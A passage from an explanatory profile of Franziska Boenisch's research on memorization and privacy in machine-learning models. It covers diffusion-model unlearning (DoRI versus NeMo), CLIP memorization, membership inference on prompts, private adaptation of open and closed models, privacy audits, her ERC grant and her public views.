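After five passes through the data, DoRI could recover only 2% of the images, compared with 39% after SISS, an existing method for removing individual images. The model's FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, improved from 14.44 to 13.61. After further training on other images, the share DoRI could recover rose only to 3%. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, 6% of the images remained recoverable.

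The method takes more computing time than pruning, and developers must already know which images the model has memorized. The team also can't prove that an image is gone, only that the attacks they tried no longer recover it. The evidence for NeMo was of the same kind, though from a much weaker test, and *Finding DoRI* overturned it.

### Which of NeMo's claims survive

| Claim in *Finding NeMo* | Status after *Finding DoRI* |
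|---|---|
| Switching off a few neurons stops verbatim copying from the original captions | Mostly survives, although 20% of images were still copied at least once in ten attempts |
| The choice of neurons matters, since random ones have almost no effect | Survives |
| Pruning barely affects the quality of ordinary images | Survives |
| The neurons trigger copying, which other parts of the model carry out | Survives for the original captions, but other inputs can trigger the same copies without these neurons |
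| Single neurons are responsible for memorizing particular images | Fails if it means that the image is stored there |
| Pruning is a lasting solution that makes other safeguards unnecessary | Fails for anyone who can run DoRI on the model |

DoRI requires full access to the model and a copy of the image, so outsiders can't use it to discover pictures they have never seen. Kowalczuk and colleagues accept that pruning is still a useful first layer of protection if a company keeps its model private and takes only text prompts. It isn't enough when the company publishes the model or has to delete someone's data. DoRI could also help show that a developer trained a model on a particular image, because its results for memorized images are so different from those for other images.

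Boenisch now presents the two results together. The abstracts for two 2026 talks, AI Safety Saarland's *Guest Talk* (2026) and the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI)'s *Guest talk* (2026), describe pruning as a way to prevent verbatim copying and then introduce evidence that memorization is not localized. The results are consistent if the pruned neurons are one trigger for an image rather than the place where the model stores it. The FCAI abstract, for a June talk in Helsinki, describes the evidence against localization as "initial".

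She has also co-organized two workshops on memorization at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), both with Dziedzic, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Niloofar Mireshghallah. The sixth organizer was Lingjuan Lyu in 2025, according to ICML's *The Impact of Memorization on Trustworthy Foundation Models* (2025), and Kamalika Chaudhuri of Meta in 2026, according to ICML's page of the same title (2026).

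### Models that link images and text

CLIP models train an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture and its caption get similar representations. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) adapted the with-and-without comparison to such pairs and found that CLIP can memorize less while performing better. Training with five captions per image instead of one lowered the average memorization score from 0.438 to 0.423 and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 63.11% to 64.88%. This is probably because CLIP memorizes pairs with wrong captions most strongly, and wrong captions don't help it with other images.

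*MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurement to models that also process audio or video. These models most strongly memorized examples whose parts did not match in meaning. In a model trained on city sounds, images of their frequencies and text, the team added noise to the representations of the 5% most memorized examples during training. This lowered the average memorization score from 0.332 to 0.262 and raised the share of searches that returned the right item among the top five results from 36.9% to 43.3%. Adding the same noise to random examples raised that share only to 37.2%, so the gain came from choosing the most memorized ones.

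## Work at CISPA: language models, the Privacy4FMs grant and her public views

Boenisch began studying privacy in language models in Toronto, where she worked on prompts that contain private data. At CISPA she turned to adapting and auditing these models, which is also the subject of her European grant.

### Private examples in prompts

A company can adapt a language model to a task by putting solved examples in the prompt, the text that comes before each query, instead of retraining the model. A prompt for sorting film reviews might contain "The movie was great" with the label "positive". If the examples come from patients or customers, they may be private. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders can work out which examples a prompt contains.

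Their attack applies membership inference to the prompt instead of the training data. The attacker submits a candidate example and checks how much probability the model assigns to the correct label, which tends to be higher if the example is in the prompt. The team tested 100 GPT-3 prompts, each containing one example from a set of encyclopedia extracts, and compared that example with 50 others. The attack's average AUC was 0.84. AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random example from the prompt higher than a random example outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

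The team's main defense, PromptPATE, adapts the vote used in PATE. The developer replaces PATE's teachers with 200 prompts, each containing different private examples. The model labels public sentences using each prompt, and a noisy vote decides the final labels. The developer discards sentences without a clear majority and puts the most useful newly labeled sentence into the final prompt, which contains no private text. The votes also leak little private information, because the same model produces all of them and they mostly agree, and because about 100 labeled sentences are enough to find a good prompt.

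On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, PromptPATE reached 92.3% accuracy at ε = 0.147 with public sentences from the same dataset, and 92.7% at ε = 0.154 with public sentences from another. (The paper's abstract gives 92.7% with ε = 0.147.) Accuracy was 95.2% with an unprotected private example in the prompt and 82.0% with no example. On the harder task of sorting questions into six types, a smaller version of GPT-3 reached 52.8% at ε = 0.281, compared with 58.7% with an unprotected example and 40.7% with none.

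### Who sees the data with open and closed models

PromptPATE protects the private examples from people who use the final prompt, but the company that runs the model receives all 200 original prompts. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) criticized this weakness in PromptPATE and similar methods. The paper compared four methods for closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's service, with private training of open models, which anyone can download and run.

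| Method | Provider sees the private examples | Provider sees users' queries |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPATE or DP-ICL on a closed model | Yes | Yes |
| DP-OPT on a closed model | Only a differentially private prompt based on them | Yes |
| Private training of a local open model | No | No |

DP-ICL answers each query by a noisy vote among about 100 prompts. DP-OPT first generates its prompt on a local open model, so the data owner needs a capable open model anyway and could adapt that one instead.

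The next table compares results at ε = 8. The costs include training and 10,000 queries. LoRA is a training method that adjusts a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches a reference summary.

| Task | Model and method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | GPT-4 Turbo, DP-ICL | 95.9% | $138.00 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Llama 3 8B, private LoRA | 96.0% | $28.38 |
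| Summarizing dialogues | GPT-4 Turbo, DP-ICL | ROUGE-L 33.4 | $3,419.42 |
| Summarizing dialogues | BART-Large, private LoRA | ROUGE-L 39.1 | $3.59 |

SST-2 is a poor test of what private data adds, since a version of GPT-3 scored 92.4% on it with no examples. Across four classification tasks, the best open model averaged 90.3% and the best closed one, Claude 2.1 with PromptPATE, averaged 84.5%. But PromptPATE ran at ε below 0.3, because its accuracy stopped improving beyond that. To compare the methods at equal ε, the team ran PromptPATE on a weaker closed model, GPT-3 Babbage. At ε = 0.1, the open model scored 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points higher than Babbage on three tasks and lower on the fourth.

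Much of the difference in cost comes from DP-ICL's use of 100 prompts per query, so a more efficient method could reduce it. The companies' interfaces also limited the closed models' performance. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.2% on the question types, which Hanke and colleagues attribute to OpenAI releasing probabilities for just 20 possible next tokens.

These models and prices are now out of date, but the privacy argument doesn't depend on them. A provider that runs the model on readable text can still see that text. The cost estimates assume open models running on rented hardware, so the data owner would also have to trust the cloud company.

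### How much privately adapted models leak

Differential privacy limits how much a model can leak in the worst case, but it does not measure how much a particular model leaks. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage and examined whether it depends on the pretraining data. Their main model was Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion weights whose pretraining data, the Pile, is public. They adapted it to six datasets. One was text from the Pile, and three were books, code and emails from the same sources that developers had held back from pretraining. The other two, a set of dialogues and German Wikipedia, were less like the Pile.

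In the strongest attack, the attacker adapts a second model in the same way, using other examples from the same dataset, and compares the two models' responses. The table shows this attack's average AUC at ε = 8.

| Adaptation method | Data from the Pile's sources | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning (trains extra inputs to each layer) | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Full fine-tuning (trains all weights) | 0.80 | 0.77 |
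| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Without differential privacy, the averages were 1.00 and 0.98. Marek and colleagues concluded that data leaks more if it resembles the pretraining data, even when it was not part of that data. Book text from the pretraining data was no more exposed (0.76) than book text excluded from it (0.77), so similarity mattered more than overlap.

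However, the evidence that similarity matters is mixed. Prefix tuning accounts for most of the gap, and fine-tuning the last layer reverses it. The dialogues, which count as dissimilar data, averaged 0.78, the same as the data from the Pile's sources. The attacker's knowledge made a larger difference. When the attacker could compare the adapted model only with the original Pythia, the averages fell to 0.55 and 0.51.

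At ε = 0.1, no attack can have an expected AUC above e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or about 0.525, if chance decides which examples go into training and δ is negligible. Yet the strongest attack averaged 0.64 on data from the Pile's sources and 0.61 on the rest, and reached 0.80 for full fine-tuning on code. If the privacy guarantee held, something other than leakage must have helped the attack. The members and non-members may have differed in some way besides membership, or the team may have raised the scores by reporting the best of several attack settings. The same cause could have inflated the results at ε = 8.

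The team also planted secret strings in the adaptation data and checked how highly the model ranked them among alternatives. At ε = 0.1, the ranking was close to chance, as expected from the privacy guarantee. The paper recommends very strict privacy levels, which its conclusion puts at ε below 0.1. This is cautious, but the membership inference results are too uncertain to show that developers need to go so low.

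### Auditing a model after training

Auditors can plant secret strings only before training. Other audits need a second dataset that closely matches the suspected training data but the developer never used, and such data is hard to find. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) solve both problems in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* by using random strings already in the training data, such as cryptographic hashes in code and in some image file names.

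A web page might contain the image name 34d42a69a258fa51222a2e94b4563007.jpg. An auditor can replace it with any number of random strings in the same format. A model that was not trained on the page should not systematically give the real string a higher probability than the random ones. If a model consistently gives real strings higher probabilities than their substitutes, the text was probably in its training data.

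The same comparison can test a claimed privacy level. The auditor ranks c candidates, of which one is real, by how likely they are to come from the training data. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, the chance that the real string is among the top r is at most

r · e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With 32 candidates, random guessing puts the real string first 3% of the time. The real string can come first at most 8% of the time at ε = 1 and 83% at ε = 5. If real strings come first much more often than 8% of the time, the true ε must be above 1. An earlier method used only two candidates, and Rossi and colleagues found that using more gave tighter estimates when ε was large. They had no open language model with differentially private pretraining, so they tested this on Pythia models they had fine-tuned on 197 strings.

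To test whether a developer had used a particular dataset, the team took 100 real strings from it and generated 127 substitutes for each. They combined several membership inference attacks into one score and tested whether the real strings ranked higher than expected by chance. Across three Pythia models and one OLMo model, this method identified the training data in all 31 tests, with p-values of 0.0031 or less. The best single attack on Pythia 12B had an average AUC of only 0.60, so combining weak evidence about individual strings can provide strong evidence that a dataset was used.

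The team found no false positives, but it ran only seven tests on data the models had not been trained on, too few to establish a low error rate. The method is also sensitive to details. For example, substitutes with the wrong pattern of capital letters can cause false positives. The attacks need the model's probabilities for each token, which providers of closed models often withhold. The team tested only open models, where it could check the results against known training data.

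### Privacy4FMs

The European Research Council is funding Privacy4FMs with about €1.5 million over five years, according to Theobald (2025), in *Protecting Against Data Leaks in Large AI Models*, CISPA's announcement of 4 September 2025. The announcement gives no start date. The project description, CISPA's *Privacy4FMS*, names three obstacles:

- Researchers know too little about the privacy risks of pretraining.
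- No formal guarantee covers pretraining and adaptation together.
- Current privacy audits are ineffective.

The lack of a joint guarantee matters because today's private adaptation methods protect only the adaptation data. If a person's emails were also in the pretraining data, the model can still leak them. Marek and colleagues found that Pythia 1B could still reproduce more than 400 pretraining passages word for word after private adaptation.

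Developers could in principle use differential privacy in both stages. In the simplest calculation the two ε values add up, so a person whose data appears in pretraining with ε = 3 and in adaptation with ε = 2 has a total of ε = 5. But private pretraining has so far made models much less accurate, and Boenisch told Theobald that she wants to make it practical without losing so much accuracy. The project also plans to build on her work on individualized privacy. According to *Privacy preservation throughout foundational model training*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, data points need different levels of protection because pretraining and adaptation data depend on each other in complex ways.

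The planned audits would connect technical results, such as an attack's success rate, to privacy risks under the GDPR. This would be useful to regulators, who cannot tell from an AUC of 0.7 whether a company has broken the law. The connection is also difficult to make, because the law's concepts do not correspond to any single number.

In the announcement, Boenisch describes the joint guarantee in the present tense, but it is still a goal. The two 2026 papers on language models acknowledge the grant and are among its first outputs, although ML Anthology lists related workshop papers from 2024 and 2025, before CISPA announced the grant. The paper on private adaptation contributes a framework for auditing pretraining and adaptation together, and the one on natural identifiers an audit tool, but neither provides the joint guarantee or the link to the GDPR.

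### Her warning about undetected leaks

Boenisch told Theobald that foundation models have become "the new Google" for many people, who ask them even very personal questions. She is most worried about leaks that nobody notices, because "anything that becomes public once stays public forever". She said current methods do not reliably detect or prevent such leaks.

A study she co-authored, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), supports part of this warning. Earlier membership inference attacks on language models had often performed poorly, but the attacks may have been too weak, so their failure did not prove that the models kept their data private. The researchers therefore used one of the strongest known attacks, which compares the target model with many reference models. They trained thousands of reference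 models with up to a billion weights each, which an ordinary attacker could not afford.

The strong attack did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. Models were more vulnerable when they trained on the same data repeatedly. In one experiment, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Many decisions about individual examples were no better than chance because they changed with random details of the training. Of the 1,000 examples that the attack rated most likely to be members, 287 were not.

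A successful attack also did not mean that the model would reproduce the text. Among the 713 true members, even the easiest to extract would have required more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it.

The study supports Boenisch's claim that detection is unreliable, at least for single examples from pretraining. It also suggests that such examples leak little when a model sees them only once, so the danger may be smaller than her warning implies. But the models were small by current standards, and a better attack could still succeed. The risk is clearer for adaptation data, where the attack used by Marek and colleagues was almost perfect against models without differential privacy.

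### Companies, politics and society

In *Episode 32* of a CISPA podcast, summarized by Koltermann (2024), Boenisch said that a few companies control language models, which makes her research harder: "We have to pay Open AI to be allowed to do research." She sees open-source models as an alternative, which fits her team's comparison of open and closed models later that year. OpenAI has since become one of her lab's sponsors, according to the acknowledgments in both 2026 papers.

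She said in the same podcast that research has to keep up with the state of the art, which is expensive and requires political support. She wants more experts to bring scientific findings into politics, but scientists are often too busy publishing and applying for money. She proposes giving them funded blocks of time for this work.

As an example of good privacy protection, Boenisch described a language model that uses an applicant's personal data to write a CV but cannot pass the data on. When she received the Werner-von-Siemens fellowship, she told Koltermann that privacy "affects every person" and that protection in a diverse society should reflect that diversity. Individualized privacy is based on the same reasoning.

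On the podcast, she also called for more support for women in computer science. She had no female role model as a student, and has found that advertising a position and hoping women will apply is not enough. She prefers to approach female students during their bachelor's degree and offer them work as research assistants.
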